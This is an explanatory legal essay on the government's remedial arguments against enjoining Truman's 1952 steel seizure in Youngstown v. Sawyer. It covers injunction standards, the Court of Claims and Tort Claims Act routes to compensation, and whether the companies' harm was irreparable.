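# The government's remedial arguments against enjoining the 1952 steel seizure

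## The steel seizure and the rules for granting an injunction

On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to seize most U.S. steel mills. The steelworkers' union had called a strike for the next morning, and Truman wanted the mills to keep running. He did not rely on any particular statute. The steel companies sued Sawyer, and on 2 June the U.S. Supreme Court held the seizure unlawful by six votes to three.

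*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* is famous for its ruling on presidential power, but the government also made an argument that did not depend on how much power a President has. It said the courts should refuse the companies an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it), mainly because the companies could collect money afterwards. The government's Supreme Court brief, the *Brief for Petitioner* (1952), spent about forty pages on this argument before turning to the Constitution.

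### From a wage dispute to a seizure

The United Steelworkers of America's contracts with the steel companies ran out on 31 December 1951. On 1 November the union gave notice that it wanted different pay and working conditions in the next contracts, but the talks that followed produced no agreement. On 22 December Truman sent the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, a federal body that helped run wartime wage controls, and the union postponed the strike it had planned for the end of the year. A panel drawn from industry, labor and the public held hearings from 10 January to 16 February 1952. On 20 March the Board recommended a wage increase and some form of "union security", which requires every worker to join the union or help pay for it. The union accepted the recommendations and the companies rejected them.

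Much of the dispute was about the price of steel. The companies would not raise wages unless they could raise prices, and the government was trying to hold prices down. According to the ABA Journal's *April 8, 1952*, the industry asked for steep price increases, federal price officials considered the request opportunistic and cut it back, and the labor talks stalled. Truman could have allowed a large price increase instead of seizing the mills. He told Congress on 9 April that this was the only other way he knew to prevent a shutdown, but that it would have wrecked the program for controlling inflation.

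On 4 April the union announced a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April, and the mills began closing and banking their fires. In a broadcast on the evening of 8 April (Truman Library, 1952), Truman said he would be failing in his oath if he did not get American troops the weapons they needed. He announced that Sawyer would take the mills and that another official would bring the companies and the union back into negotiations.

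Truman ordered the seizure in *Executive Order 10340*, published by the Truman Library. He began by recalling the national emergency he had proclaimed in December 1950. He then found that nearly all weapons and the atomic energy program needed steel, and that a stoppage would add to the danger facing soldiers in the field. He cited as his authority "the Constitution and laws of the United States" and his position as Commander in Chief.

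Sawyer signed his own order the same night, and it took effect at midnight. It covered 74 companies, according to a Truman Library photograph caption.

The seizure left almost everyone in place. Sawyer's telegram to the companies appears in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Transcript of Record* (1952), the printed file of papers from the lower courts. He called on each company president "as a loyal and patriotic citizen" to serve as Operating Manager for the United States. Each was to fly the flag over the premises, post a notice of the government's possession, and keep separate books while the government operated the company. Officers and employees were to continue their usual duties. The companies could still collect their bills, pay interest on their debts and pay dividends to their shareholders. Sawyer excluded coal and metal mines, as well as railroads whose workers came under a separate labor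 law.

The seizure gave Sawyer final authority over the mills. Managers kept their functions "except so far as" he might provide otherwise, and Truman's order let him set the terms of employment. That power worried the companies more than the flags did. The union called off its strike at once, and production continued without a break for three weeks. But a fresh round of talks failed, and around 20 April Sawyer indicated that he thought he should start considering new terms for the workers himself. The companies took this to mean that he was about to raise wages with their money.

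### The case in the courts

A *temporary restraining order* is a short emergency order that a plaintiff asks for when there is no time for a proper hearing on interim relief. A *preliminary injunction* comes after such a hearing and stops the defendant's conduct while the lawsuit continues. A *permanent injunction* comes at the end of the lawsuit, if the plaintiff wins. A *stay* suspends a lower court's order while a higher court reviews it.

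The companies named Sawyer as the defendant and not Truman, since it was very doubtful that a court could enjoin a President in person. Three of them, Youngstown, Republic and Bethlehem, went to court first. U.S. Steel, Jones & Laughlin, Armco and a smaller firm, E. J. Lavino, filed suits of their own, and a lawyer for Republic told the district court that the plaintiffs between them made 70 percent of the country's steel. The case then moved very fast:

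- **8 April.** On the night of the seizure, company lawyers asked Judge Bastian of the federal district court in Washington for temporary restraining orders. He declined to act until the government had notice.
- **9 April.** Judge Holtzoff of the same court heard both sides at 11 a.m. and refused the restraining orders.
- **24 and 25 April.** A third district judge, Judge Pine, heard the companies' motions for preliminary injunctions.
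- **29 April.** Pine announced that he would grant them, on the ground that the seizure was unconstitutional. The union called its members out on strike.
- **30 April.** Pine signed the formal orders and refused to stay them. Later that day the court of appeals stayed them until 4:30 p.m. on 2 May, and for longer if anyone had petitioned the Supreme Court by then.
- **1 May.** The court of appeals turned down the companies' request to attach a protective condition to the stay.
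- **2 May.** Five of the nine appeals judges explained the stay in an opinion, Edgerton, Prettyman and colleagues (1952), *Sawyer v. United States Steel Co*: they had wanted to keep the dispute alive for the higher courts to decide. Both sides petitioned the Supreme Court, and the union called off its strike.
- **3 May.** The Supreme Court took the case without waiting for the court of appeals to decide it. By its order, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. Et Al. v. Sawyer* (1952), it stayed Pine's injunction but barred Sawyer from changing any term of employment unless the companies and the union both agreed. Justices Burton and Frankfurter would have let the court of appeals go first.
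- **12 and 13 May.** The Supreme Court heard argument.
- **2 June.** The Court affirmed Pine's judgment.

The final decision came eight weeks after the seizure, and no court held a trial. The judges worked from the companies' complaints, sworn statements from both sides and the arguments of counsel. As a result, several of the government's points concerned facts about harm that nobody had tested by cross-examination.

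### What a plaintiff had to show

In 1952, a court that found an official acting illegally did not have to order the official to stop, and the government's remedial case rested on this rule. Holtzoff (1952), in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, refused the restraining orders on 9 April and stated that a plaintiff must show both that the conduct is illegal and that the plaintiff's rights need the protection of such a drastic remedy. A company could therefore be denied an injunction even if it was right about the Constitution.

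The reason is partly historical. American courts inherited from England a division between two kinds of court. Courts of *law* awarded money, while courts of *equity* could order a person to act or to stop, and could jail anyone who disobeyed. Equity began as a supplement for cases in which the law courts had no useful remedy, so its judges turned away plaintiffs for whom a money award was enough. Congress wrote that limit into the first Judiciary Act in 1789. By 1952 the same federal judges exercised both powers, but they still preferred to award money when that was enough.

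The preference for damages over injunctions also has practical reasons that do not depend on English history. A court awards damages after a trial but grants a preliminary injunction before one, so the judge may be stopping something that later turns out to be lawful, and the defendant cannot always get back the lost time. Damages also let the defendant go ahead with a project and pay for the harm, while an injunction stops it. A judge will want a good reason to enjoin a project such as a dam or a war.

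An *adequate remedy at law* is a money award good enough to make an injunction unnecessary. Suppose a supplier fails to deliver ordinary coal. The buyer can get coal elsewhere and sue for the difference in price, so money makes up for the loss. But if a neighbor is about to cut down a two-hundred-year-old oak on someone else's land, the owner can get damages afterwards, but no sum will replace the tree. This is *irreparable harm*, which a later money award could not make good. A loss can be very large without being irreparable. It can also be irreparable because it is hard to measure or because there is nobody to collect from.

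The two requirements overlap so much that lawyers often treat them as one, but a plaintiff can meet one without the other. The adequacy of a legal remedy depends partly on whether a court will hear the claim and whether a defendant must pay, and a plaintiff whose loss is fully measurable may have no such court. That possibility caused the government a good deal of difficulty in 1952.

Even when a plaintiff showed irreparable harm, the judge still had to weigh the *balance of harms*, comparing what the plaintiff would suffer without an injunction with what the defendant and the public would suffer with one. The government cited *Yakus v. United States*, a 1944 wartime price-control case in which the Supreme Court had said that a preliminary injunction is never strictly a matter of right, even where the plaintiff faces irreparable injury. It also cited a footnote in *Hurley v. Kincaid*, a case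 about flood-control works on the Mississippi, where the Court had said that when large public interests are at stake, a court of equity should step in only on a clear showing of need. The government wanted that standard applied to permanent injunctions as well as preliminary ones, and it asked the justices to dismiss the companies' suits outright.

### Two ways to get money from the United States

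Whether money was an adequate remedy depended on whether the companies could collect any. They had no realistic hope of collecting it from Sawyer. Herman Spoerer, Youngstown's director of industrial relations, swore in an affidavit that the wage increases alone would probably cost the company millions of dollars a year, and that Sawyer was not rich enough to pay such a judgment. The money would have to come from the United States, which nobody can sue without its consent. Congress had consented to suits in two statutes that seemed relevant.

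The older statute, the Tucker Act, lets owners sue the United States for money, including compensation for a taking. A taking is the government's acquisition of private property for public use, and the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" for it. In 1952 such suits went to the Court of Claims, a special court in Washington. The Act covered claims founded on the Constitution, an act of Congress, a regulation of an executive department or a contract with the government. It did not cover torts, which are civil wrongs such as trespass or negligence.

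The government usually takes property by going to court to condemn it, but sometimes officials take it without doing so first. Federal engineers had built dams and river works that flooded private land, and the owners had sued afterwards and collected. The Fifth Amendment does not require the government to pay first, and an owner cannot defeat a lawful taking by refusing to sell. The government's idea that an owner might temporarily lose a steel mill and receive only money was therefore not strange, since any owner whose property is lawfully taken is in the same position.

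The Supreme Court had indicated in earlier cases that a suit for compensation could succeed only if the official who took the property had lawful authority to take it. The companies' whole complaint was that Truman and Sawyer had no such authority. If the companies were right, they apparently could not win compensation in the Court of Claims.

The other statute, the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, lets people sue the United States for some wrongs committed by its employees. It appeared to give the steel companies a remedy if the seizure was unlawful, while they could go to the Court of Claims if it was lawful. Government lawyers made this argument to Holtzoff on 9 April, and he agreed. But one exception in the Act bars any claim based on what an employee does, with due care, in carrying out a statute or regulation, *whether or not the statute or regulation is valid*. Sawyer had been carrying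 out an order from the President. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the government was citing this exception in a footnote to its own brief and relying on the Court of Claims.

### The government's four arguments

In the district court the government had put its claim of presidential power near the top of its list of grounds and its points about remedy at the bottom. In the Supreme Court it reversed the order. It argued there that:

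1. The companies had an adequate remedy at law, because they could sue for just compensation in the Court of Claims.
2. The companies had not shown irreparable harm, because their own managers still ran the mills, most of the injuries they feared were guesswork, and any wage increase would have a cost in dollars.
3. Whatever harm the companies might suffer, the harm to the country from a halt in steel production in the middle of a war would be far greater.
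4. Since a court could dispose of the case on any of these grounds, it should not decide whether the Constitution gave the President power to seize the mills.

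## Whether the companies could be paid for an unlawful seizure

The government gave three accounts of how the steel companies would be compensated. On 9 April its lawyers argued that the companies could recover under the Tucker Act if the seizure was lawful and under the Federal Tort Claims Act if it was not. By 2 May they had dropped the argument about the Tort Claims Act. In their Supreme Court brief, a few days later, they argued that the Tucker Act would cover the companies whether or not the seizure was lawful.

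### The concessions Judge Holtzoff relied on

Holmes Baldridge, an Assistant Attorney General, represented Sawyer on 9 April. Judge Holtzoff asked him whether the government planned to bring condemnation proceedings. Baldridge said it did not, and agreed that this left the companies to sue in the Court of Claims. That bothered Holtzoff, who thought that *eminent domain*, the government's power to take private property for public use, required an Act of Congress. Baldridge replied that the seizure was a legal taking, but he would not call it eminent domain. Holtzoff asked what other kind of legal taking there was, and Baldridge said he was not prepared to answer.

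The government's lawyer was prepared to concede that the companies could sue whether the seizure was lawful or not, and Holtzoff agreed. Holtzoff had already decided that the balance of harms favored the government, and he wrote that the concessions "fortified" this conclusion. The prospect of payment helped to defeat the companies' motions.

Bruce Bromley, who represented Bethlehem, did not want the concessions. He pointed to the exception in the Tort Claims Act for employees carrying out a statute or regulation. Holtzoff thought the exception did not apply because a regulation lays down a general rule, and Truman had ordered Sawyer to do one particular thing. Bromley also doubted that Baldridge's concessions would bind the government once the companies reached the Court of Claims. Holtzoff acknowledged that officials' concessions do not normally bind the United States, but he thought Baldridge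 was senior enough that the Department of Justice would surely honor his.

### The tort claim disappears

The Department withdrew half of this argument within about three weeks. At the hearing on the companies' motions for preliminary injunctions, Baldridge conceded to Judge Pine that a suit for just compensation presupposed a lawful taking. He again argued that the companies could bring a tort claim if the taking was unlawful. When Pine asked how he answered the cases the companies had cited against the tort claim, Baldridge said that he had asked for a week to reply to their briefs and had not had time to read them.

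Pine (1952), in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, briefly rejected both routes to payment. He treated Truman's order as a regulation, so the exception in the Tort Claims Act ruled out a tort suit. In the Court of Claims, owners who sue for a taking often rely on an implied contract, under which the government is understood to promise payment for the property it takes. Relying on *Hooe v. United States* (1910) and *United States v. North American Transportation & Trading Co.* (1920), both Supreme Court cases, Pine held that no such promise arises from a seizure that the law does not authorize. He added that money would be inadequate in any case but did not explain why.

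Judge Pine could be this brief because he had already ruled that the seizure was illegal, which left little to decide about payment. He had used *Hooe* in that earlier part of his opinion too, to show that eminent domain belongs to Congress and not to the President. The government complained in its *Brief for Petitioner* that he had reversed the normal procedure and should have considered remedies first.

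In their Supreme Court brief, *Brief for Plaintiff Companies*, the companies also objected that the Tort Claims Act covers only what an employee does within the scope of his office, and that Sawyer was acting outside it if the seizure was unlawful. This objection was weaker than the exception, which was enough to defeat the tort claim without it. Holtzoff had already answered it on 9 April with the example of a department store's delivery driver. No store authorizes its drivers to be negligent, but it still pays when one of them has an accident on its business. An official can likewise do something unlawful while doing his job.

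The government's petition to the Supreme Court on 2 May did not mention the tort claim. In their *Memorandum on Behalf of Respondents*, the companies told the justices that Sawyer's lawyers had wholly abandoned the claim. They added that the petition did not mention *Hooe*, *North American* or a third unfavorable case, *Larson v. Domestic and Foreign Commerce Corp.* (1949). The petition contained only a footnote asserting, without citing authority, that the Fifth Amendment clearly gave the companies an adequate legal remedy.

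### Why the argument looked circular

It helps to set out who might have paid the companies in each case.

| If the seizure was | Who might pay | Under which authority | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful | The United States, in the Court of Claims | The Fifth Amendment and the Tucker Act | *Hooe* and *North American* required authority from Congress, and Truman claimed his from the Constitution |
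| Unlawful | Sawyer himself | The ordinary law of torts | He did not have the money |
| Unlawful | The United States, in a district court | The Federal Tort Claims Act | The exception for employees carrying out a regulation |
| Unlawful | The United States, in the Court of Claims | The Tucker Act | *Hooe*, *North American* and *Larson* |

On this view, the companies could probably collect compensation if the seizure was lawful, but then there was no wrong for a court to enjoin. If it was unlawful, they apparently had no one to collect from. They therefore had an adequate remedy only when they had no right to an injunction. A judge could not decide whether they had an adequate remedy without first deciding whether the seizure was lawful, which was the question the government wanted the courts to leave alone.

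The Court in *Hooe*, as the *Brief for Plaintiff Companies* quotes it, reasoned that the Fifth Amendment's compensation clause restrains the government, not officers who act without legislative authority. If an officer takes property for public use without authorization from an Act of Congress, express or by necessary implication, his taking "is not the act of the government." In *North American*, the Court required authority either directly from Congress or from an official on whom Congress had conferred the power.

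Both sides quoted *Larson*, but the two passages together help the companies. The government relied on a footnote in which the Court said that an owner who can sue for compensation cannot also complain that the taking violates the Fifth Amendment. The companies relied on a later footnote, in which the Court said that a plaintiff could sue for breach of contract in the Court of Claims only if the official had acted within his authority. On this reading, an owner has no Fifth Amendment complaint if he can collect compensation, but he can collect it only if the official had authority, so the government's argument is circular in the same way as before.

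Even if the seizure was lawful, *Hooe* and *North American*, taken literally, could leave the companies unpaid, because both require authority from Congress and Truman said that his came from the Constitution. The government had an answer in *Jacobs v. United States* (1933), a flooding case in which the Court held that the right to compensation came from the Fifth Amendment itself and needed no recognition by statute. But Congress had authorized the works that caused the flooding in *Jacobs*, so the Court did not have to decide whether the President alone could create the same liability.

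The companies also did not have to prove that the Court of Claims would turn them away. The government claimed, in Pine's summary, that they had a "plain, adequate, and complete" remedy, so to defeat the injunction on this ground it had to show much more than a chance of payment. Three Supreme Court opinions seemed to rule out a suit for payment, so the remedy was hardly plain. The government offered four answers to this problem.

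### Takings that Congress had authorized by other means

In its most careful argument, the government assumed that the companies were right that the Court of Claims could pay only for authorized takings. Its *Brief for Petitioner* argued that the seizure met this rule because Congress had authorized the President to take steel mills, and he had merely used a different procedure.

It found the authority in two statutes that the companies had mentioned in their complaints. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 let the President place vital defense orders with a manufacturer and seize the plant if the manufacturer refused or failed to fill them. Section 201 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 let him acquire property whenever he deemed it necessary for national defense. He could requisition personal property by administrative order, but to take real property, including the temporary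 use of a plant, he had to bring a condemnation case. The owner could then keep possession until the government filed a declaration of taking and deposited its estimate of the compensation.

The government admitted that it had followed neither procedure, saying that condemnation under section 201 was too cumbersome and slow for the crisis. This argument was slightly awkward for the Department of Justice, because the original 1950 Act had let the President requisition real property too, and Congress had switched to condemnation in 1951 at the Department's own suggestion. The Department's lawyers explained in a footnote that the change was meant to be convenient and efficient, not to obstruct the acquisition of real property.

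The government argued that skipping the procedure did not matter under *Hurley v. Kincaid* (1932). Kincaid owned land that federal flood-control works on the Mississippi would expose to flooding. The statutes, as the government described them, required officials to file a condemnation petition and deposit money before taking possession. The officials had done neither, and Kincaid asked for an injunction to stop the works until they did. The Supreme Court refused. Congress had authorized a taking, so Kincaid could sue under the Tucker Act and collect as much as he would have received in a condemnation case. Even if the officials were acting illegally, the only illegality Kincaid alleged was their failure to pay him first, and the Fifth Amendment does not require payment in advance.

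Owners had collected in the same way in the earlier flooding cases, and in cases where officials started a condemnation case, occupied the property, and later abandoned the case. The government did not escape payment in any of these cases by pointing out that its officials should have used a different procedure.

The companies accepted that, under *Hurley*, an owner could sue for compensation when an official had statutory authority but did not fully comply with the statutory procedure. Sawyer's lawyers had said in the district court that this sort of illegality "does not go to the essence of the taking." The companies argued that the illegality in the steel case did go to the essence, because nobody had authorized the taking at all.

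Much therefore depended on whether the two statutes covered the mills. Section 18 gives the government little help, because the power applies only if a manufacturer has received a defense order and failed to fill it, and no President can waive that condition. Youngstown alleged in its complaint, printed in the U.S. Supreme Court record, that no government agency had placed such an order with it. Bromley told Holtzoff the same about Bethlehem and the other plaintiffs in court that day. He added that a company could hardly be guilty of refusing an order when a strike had closed its plants.

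Section 201 is much better for the government. It depended on the President's own judgment about national defense, it expressly covered the temporary use of facilities, and Truman had made findings of roughly the right kind. But as in *Hurley*, the government had made neither the court filing nor the deposit.

But the comparison with *Hurley* has a weakness, because Kincaid complained only that the government had not paid him before it flooded his land, which a later payment would fully remedy. The companies complained that nobody had power to take their mills in this way, and that Sawyer was about to use that supposed power to set their workers' wages. They also argued that the protections in section 201 were deliberate. Congress had allowed the requisition of personal property only after a valuation and an offer of payment, and had required court proceedings for real property. They said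 the seizure also conflicted with other legislation, including the labor law that Congress had passed for strikes that threatened the nation. If they were right, Truman's error was more than procedural.

This argument avoids the circularity. A court could decide that section 201 authorized a taking of this general kind and send the companies to the Court of Claims without considering what the Constitution allowed. The government could also consistently defend the seizure under the Constitution while relying on a statute for the payment, since *Hurley* shows that the Treasury can be obliged to pay for a taking even if the method was illegal. But the court would still have to decide whether Congress had meant section 201 to be the *only* way of taking real property for defense, which was a large part of the companies' case on the merits.

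### Cases that paid without asking about authority

The government next suggested that the companies might be able to recover compensation even if the seizure was unauthorized. Its lawyers conceded that courts had often said or assumed that a suit for compensation requires an authorized taking. They claimed only that this rule was not firmly settled and that recent courts tended to ignore it.

The government first tried to narrow the old cases. It said that *Hooe* involved an officer who had gone beyond an express limit on his authority, and that there was no such limit on the steel seizure. It also said that *North American* rested on unusual facts. The lack of authority had helped the owner in that case, because the claim would have been too late if the officer who first took the land had been acting with authority. These are fair points about what the two cases decided, but the Court had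 stated the rule in general terms in both.

The government then cited newer decisions, mostly from the Court of Claims. In *Oro Fino Consolidated Mines v. United States*, that court had said that the government cannot escape liability for property it took and kept by pleading that it lacked authority to take it. In *Idaho Maryland Mines Corp. v. United States*, decided on 6 May 1952, three days after the Supreme Court agreed to hear the steel case, it said that an owner might collect even if the regulation that took his property was arbitrary and therefore unconstitutional. These decisions were the government's best evidence because they came from the court where the companies would have to sue. But the Supreme Court could overrule that court, and had itself decided *Hooe*.

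The Supreme Court decisions that helped the government were mainly ones that did not address whether a taking was authorized. In *Portsmouth Co. v. United States* (1922), a case about artillery fire over private land, the Court had said that the owner must establish authority. In *United States v. Causby* (1946), it awarded compensation to a landowner for low military flights over his property without discussing whether the military had authority to make them. The government inferred that the requirement had faded by then. It drew the same inference from *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), where the Court upheld an award to the owner of a seized coal mine.

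The companies answered that the Civil Aeronautics Act had authorized the taking in *Causby*, and that in *Pewee* both sides had agreed not to contest the seizure's legality. This seems right, because a court that does not discuss an official's authority when nobody disputes it has not held that authority is irrelevant. The government's one good reply was that authority, if it mattered, would affect the court's *jurisdiction*, meaning its power to hear the case, and a court can raise a defect in its own jurisdiction even when the parties do not. Perhaps the justices in *Pewee* would have said something if they had thought there was a problem, but their silence is weak support for the government's position. *Larson* also interrupts the supposed trend, since the Court said nothing about authority in *Causby* in 1946, said in *Larson* in 1949 that a suit depended on it, and said nothing again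 in *Pewee* in 1951.

The government also cited cases about property taken under the Trading with the Enemy Act. The Supreme Court had let the owners sue under the Tucker Act because the remedy in the Trading with the Enemy Act was too narrow. These cases show that the Court wanted owners to have some way of collecting. But a statute authorized those takings, so the owners did not have the companies' problem of seeking payment for a seizure that no statute authorized.

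If authority no longer mattered, the Court of Claims would pay in every case in the table where the United States had taken and used property, and the circularity would disappear. But the Supreme Court had not said that, and three years earlier it had said that authority did matter.

The government also made a narrower version of the argument, based on the purpose of the authority rule. It suggested that the rule exists to stop executive officials from defying express prohibitions by Congress, and to stop minor officials from seizing property needlessly, for personal reasons or in collusion with the owner. It said neither concern applied to a President who acted openly in an emergency and whom Congress had not forbidden to act.

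The second purpose does not apply to Truman, since nobody suspected him of a corrupt bargain with the steel industry. The first is harder for the government, because whether Congress had in effect forbidden the seizure was a main dispute between the two sides. A court could not rely on the absence of a prohibition until it had settled that dispute, so this version of the argument is still circular.

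### A claim founded on a regulation

The government also relied on the text of the Tucker Act, which covers claims founded on "any regulation of an executive department" and does not require the regulation to be valid. The government argued that Truman's executive order directed a taking and contemplated compensation, so the companies' claim would be founded on that order even if the order was unconstitutional.

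This reading fits the exception in the Tort Claims Act, as the government noted in its *Brief for Petitioner*. If the Tucker Act covers the claims that the exception excludes, owners whose property the government takes under an invalid regulation still have a remedy, but they have to sue in a different court.

It also meant that the government had changed its position on whether Truman's order was a regulation. The tort claim of 9 April could survive only if the order was not a regulation, as Holtzoff had held. The new argument required the order to be a regulation, so by May the government had abandoned Holtzoff's view and agreed with Pine.

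The text poses other problems for the government's argument. In the Tort Claims Act, Congress specified that it meant a regulation "whether or not" it was valid. The Tucker Act has no such words, so the natural inference is that Congress meant only a valid regulation there. The order also came from the President, who is not an executive department. Sawyer's order taking possession of the mills came from the Department of Commerce and would have fit the wording better, but the government relied on Truman's. It cited no case in which this clause had allowed an owner to collect under a void regulation, and it said only that the Court of Claims "would appear" to have jurisdiction.

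Logically, this argument avoids the circularity entirely. The companies would be paid whether the order was valid or void, so no court would need to decide which it was. But it has the least support of the arguments. A plaintiff who relied on it and gave up an injunction would be risking a steel mill on an untested reading of one clause.

### The promise not to object

The government's lawyers had said in three courts that the companies could sue for compensation. To answer any remaining doubt, they now promised that, if there was no injunction, the government would not object to the Court of Claims' jurisdiction on the ground that the taking was invalid. The companies would obviously not raise that objection themselves, so the government argued that its promise should be enough in a practical matter like an injunction. It added that the promise was established policy, since it had not raised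 this defense in *Pewee* either.

The companies replied in the *Brief for Plaintiff Companies* that government lawyers have no power to give up the government's defenses, and cited several cases. They added that the supposed concession was only a statement about the law, and that courts do not have to accept what lawyers agree the law is.

The government's own brief makes this reply stronger than the companies made it. A few pages before the promise, in its discussion of *Pewee*, the government argued that any requirement of authority would be jurisdictional and that courts may raise such questions themselves. If so, the promise not to raise the issue hardly matters, because it could not give the Court of Claims jurisdiction, and the court could dismiss the case on its own if it noticed that the taking was unauthorized.

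Holtzoff had trusted the Department of Justice not to repudiate Baldridge's two concessions. By the time of its Supreme Court brief, about a month later, the Department had abandoned one of them and was citing the exception that Bromley had warned about on 9 April. This need not have been bad faith. The concession was wrong in law, at least in Pine's view, and a lawyer who discovers such a mistake ought to stop making it. But because the government can properly withdraw a mistaken concession about the law, such a concession is poor security for a company giving up an injunction.

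The government anticipated the worry that its future lawyers might go back on the promise, and cited *International Paper Co. v. United States* (1931) in response. During the First World War, the Secretary of War had requisitioned what the government needed from the company. When the company sued for payment, the government tried several defenses and eventually argued that Congress had not authorized the requisition. Justice Holmes wrote that the government had used its power without difficulty until the time came to pay, and that the Court would give "scant consideration to such a repudiation of responsibility." In 1952 the government told the justices that any court would treat a future change of position the same way.

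The case is less reassuring than the quotation suggests, partly because the government had done what the steel companies feared. It took property in an emergency and then, to avoid paying, denied that it had the authority to take it. A company that gave up its injunction would face a government with every incentive to do this again. The government needed to say that the seizure was authorized while the mills were running, but it would save money by saying the reverse once the emergency was over.

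Holmes also accepted as a sufficient answer a section of the National Defense Act of 1916 that let the President place compulsory orders with manufacturers in wartime, so he did not hold that authority was unnecessary. He dismissed only a "technical defect" that officials would have fixed at once if anyone had mentioned it. In the steel case, the companies had raised the defect from the first night, and the government was defending the seizure without curing it. *International Paper* actually supports the argument from section 201, because there too the owner could point to a statute that came close enough to authorizing the taking.

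Without such a statute, the promise does not resolve the circularity. It changes who is likely to object to payment, but does not settle whether the Court of Claims has power to order it.

### Whether payment should be available at all

The companies also replied that, whatever the Court of Claims would do, the law *ought* not to guarantee payment for unauthorized takings if the guarantee would rule out an injunction.

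The companies reasoned that if owners could always collect compensation, they would always have an adequate remedy at law and could never get an injunction against a taking. Any official could then take what he liked and leave the Treasury to pay. In their *Brief for Plaintiff Companies*, they said this would expose the Treasury to "incalculable expense" and citizens to arbitrary action. The point is sound, because Congress decides what the United States spends, and an official who can create a binding debt by seizing property can spend money that Congress never voted. The companies estimated that the wage increases and other changes Sawyer might order would cost them hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and the government was proposing that they recover such losses from the United States.

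The companies relied on *Catlin v. United States* (1945) to show the danger to owners. The Court there considered a reading of a condemnation statute under which owners would permanently lose title and either have no chance to contest the taking's validity or have to accept the compensation due for a valid taking. It said this reading would raise a serious question about the statute's validity. The companies argued more broadly that the Fifth Amendment requires due process of law as well as just compensation, and that paying the owner satisfies only the second requirement.

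*Catlin* does not quite establish that. The Court raised only a "serious question," as a reason for reading a statute in a particular way. Nor are owners always entitled to an injunction, since Kincaid did not get one. The two cases are compatible if an owner must accept money when the dispute is about how or when the government pays, but not when it is about whether the official had any power to take the property. The companies took this position themselves. They accepted that living in an organized society might require owners to submit to money damages when a taking is lawful, or when the only dispute is over something incidental such as the date of payment.

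The government could reasonably answer that every owner holds property subject to eminent domain. If Congress had passed a seizure statute in April 1952, the companies would have lost control of the same mills and received the same compensation. It is not obvious why that compensation would be adequate only if Congress had authorized the seizure.

Even if the companies could be paid, an injunction would protect something besides the value of the mills. If a seizure needs a statute, Congress has to debate it and vote for it, and can attach conditions, as it had in section 201 when it required a deposit in court. An owner who can only sue for money afterwards loses these protections, even if it is paid in full. The government's narrowest argument, which would guarantee payment only when the President himself ordered the seizure, has the same problem. It would rule out collusion by minor officials,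 but it would also prevent the courts from stopping an unauthorized seizure by the official with the most power to carry it out.

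## Whether the harm to the companies was irreparable

Even if the Court of Claims would hear the companies, a money award was an adequate remedy only if it could compensate them for the harm the seizure caused. The government said it could, and that there would probably be little harm to compensate. The companies said that most of the harm they faced could not be measured in money. They most feared orders from Sawyer that would disrupt the running of the mills and a wage increase they could never reverse.

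### Managers under orders

The government thought most of the companies' complaints failed because the same people ran the mills after the seizure as before it. In its *Brief for Petitioner* it relied on *Marion & Rye Valley Railway Company v. United States* (1926), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a short railroad line. In December 1917 the President had proclaimed that he was taking possession of the country's railroads. The railway later sued for $14,425.94 as compensation for the next six months and lost. Federal officials had sent it a few general notices but never a specific order, and it had run its line exactly as before and kept the earnings, so the government had taken nothing of value and owed it nothing.

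The steel companies had also alleged that Sawyer's agents might disrupt their relations with customers, disclose their trade secrets or damage their plants. In footnote 53 of its brief, the government called these allegations "wholly speculative, if not imaginary" and cited the orders that left management and ordinary business alone.

The fear about trade secrets had some basis. U.S. Steel filed a *Chronology of Labor Dispute* (1952) and affidavits from two of its vice presidents, Lewis Parsons and John Stephens. Stephens quoted an order of 11 April in which Sawyer set up an organization inside the Commerce Department to help him operate the industry. One division would collect production reports, and another would audit the companies and carry out inspections. But officials who inspected the mills would not necessarily publish the companies' trade secrets, and the companies did not press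 the point in their Supreme Court argument on irreparable harm.

The companies also objected to the uncertainty that the seizure created. In the *Brief for Plaintiff Companies*, they said that a steel company has to fit each day's decisions to its plans for the next, and that Sawyer could now revise or revoke any decision at any moment. Their example was the Fairless Works, a huge plant that U.S. Steel was building in Pennsylvania. Parsons swore that it was about 35 percent complete on 1 January 1952 and that the company expected to finish most of it by the end of the year. Managers had to make daily investment decisions about the plant without knowing whether those decisions would stand.

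The companies compared their position to a *cloud on title*, a doubtful claim against property that makes the property hard to sell or borrow against. Courts of equity had always been willing to remove such clouds, because the value of deals that never happened is hard to prove. The comparison is good in principle, but Parsons did not identify any decision that the seizure had delayed or changed, and he said only that its effect on the Fairless Works "may be irreparable." On the evidence about management alone, the government was probably right that the companies had shown little more than a risk.

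The threat of higher wages was much more definite. Sawyer said on television on 20 April that there would "certainly be some wage increases granted." This prospect also distinguishes the steel companies from the Marion & Rye Valley Railway, whose owners never had to pay anyone more because of the railway's seizure.

### The strike that the seizure prevented

The government next argued that the companies were measuring their harm from the wrong starting point. Without the seizure, a strike would have idled the mills, so in the government's view the companies should have subtracted the strike losses they avoided from the cost of any wage increase.

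The government took the principle from *United States v. Sponenbarger* (1939). The owner of land in a planned floodway had sued for compensation, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that there was no taking. The land had not flooded since Congress passed the flood-control law, the owner had kept possession, and the government appeared to have abandoned the floodway. In the passage the government quoted, the Court added that if public works slightly damage land but greatly benefit it overall, paying the owner would be a "special bounty."

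*Sponenbarger* does not fit the steel case very well. In that case the government had not taken the land, but it openly took the mills, and a wage bill of many millions of dollars is not slight damage. It is also unclear how much the companies benefited from the seizure. They had been prepared to face a strike rather than accept the Wage Stabilization Board's terms without higher prices. A strike hurts both sides, which is why it usually ends in a bargain. The seizure spared the union's members that harm too, since they were still paid while Sawyer prepared to give them some of what they would have struck for.

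The government had a better point about U.S. Steel's conduct in court. At the hearing before Judge Pine, the company suggested that he leave the seizure in place and forbid only changes to wages and working conditions. The government said that this would put the companies in an "enviable situation", with their mills running, no strike and no pressure to concede anything to the union. It suspected that all the companies wanted this and that the others had not said so because they could not defend such a one-sided request.

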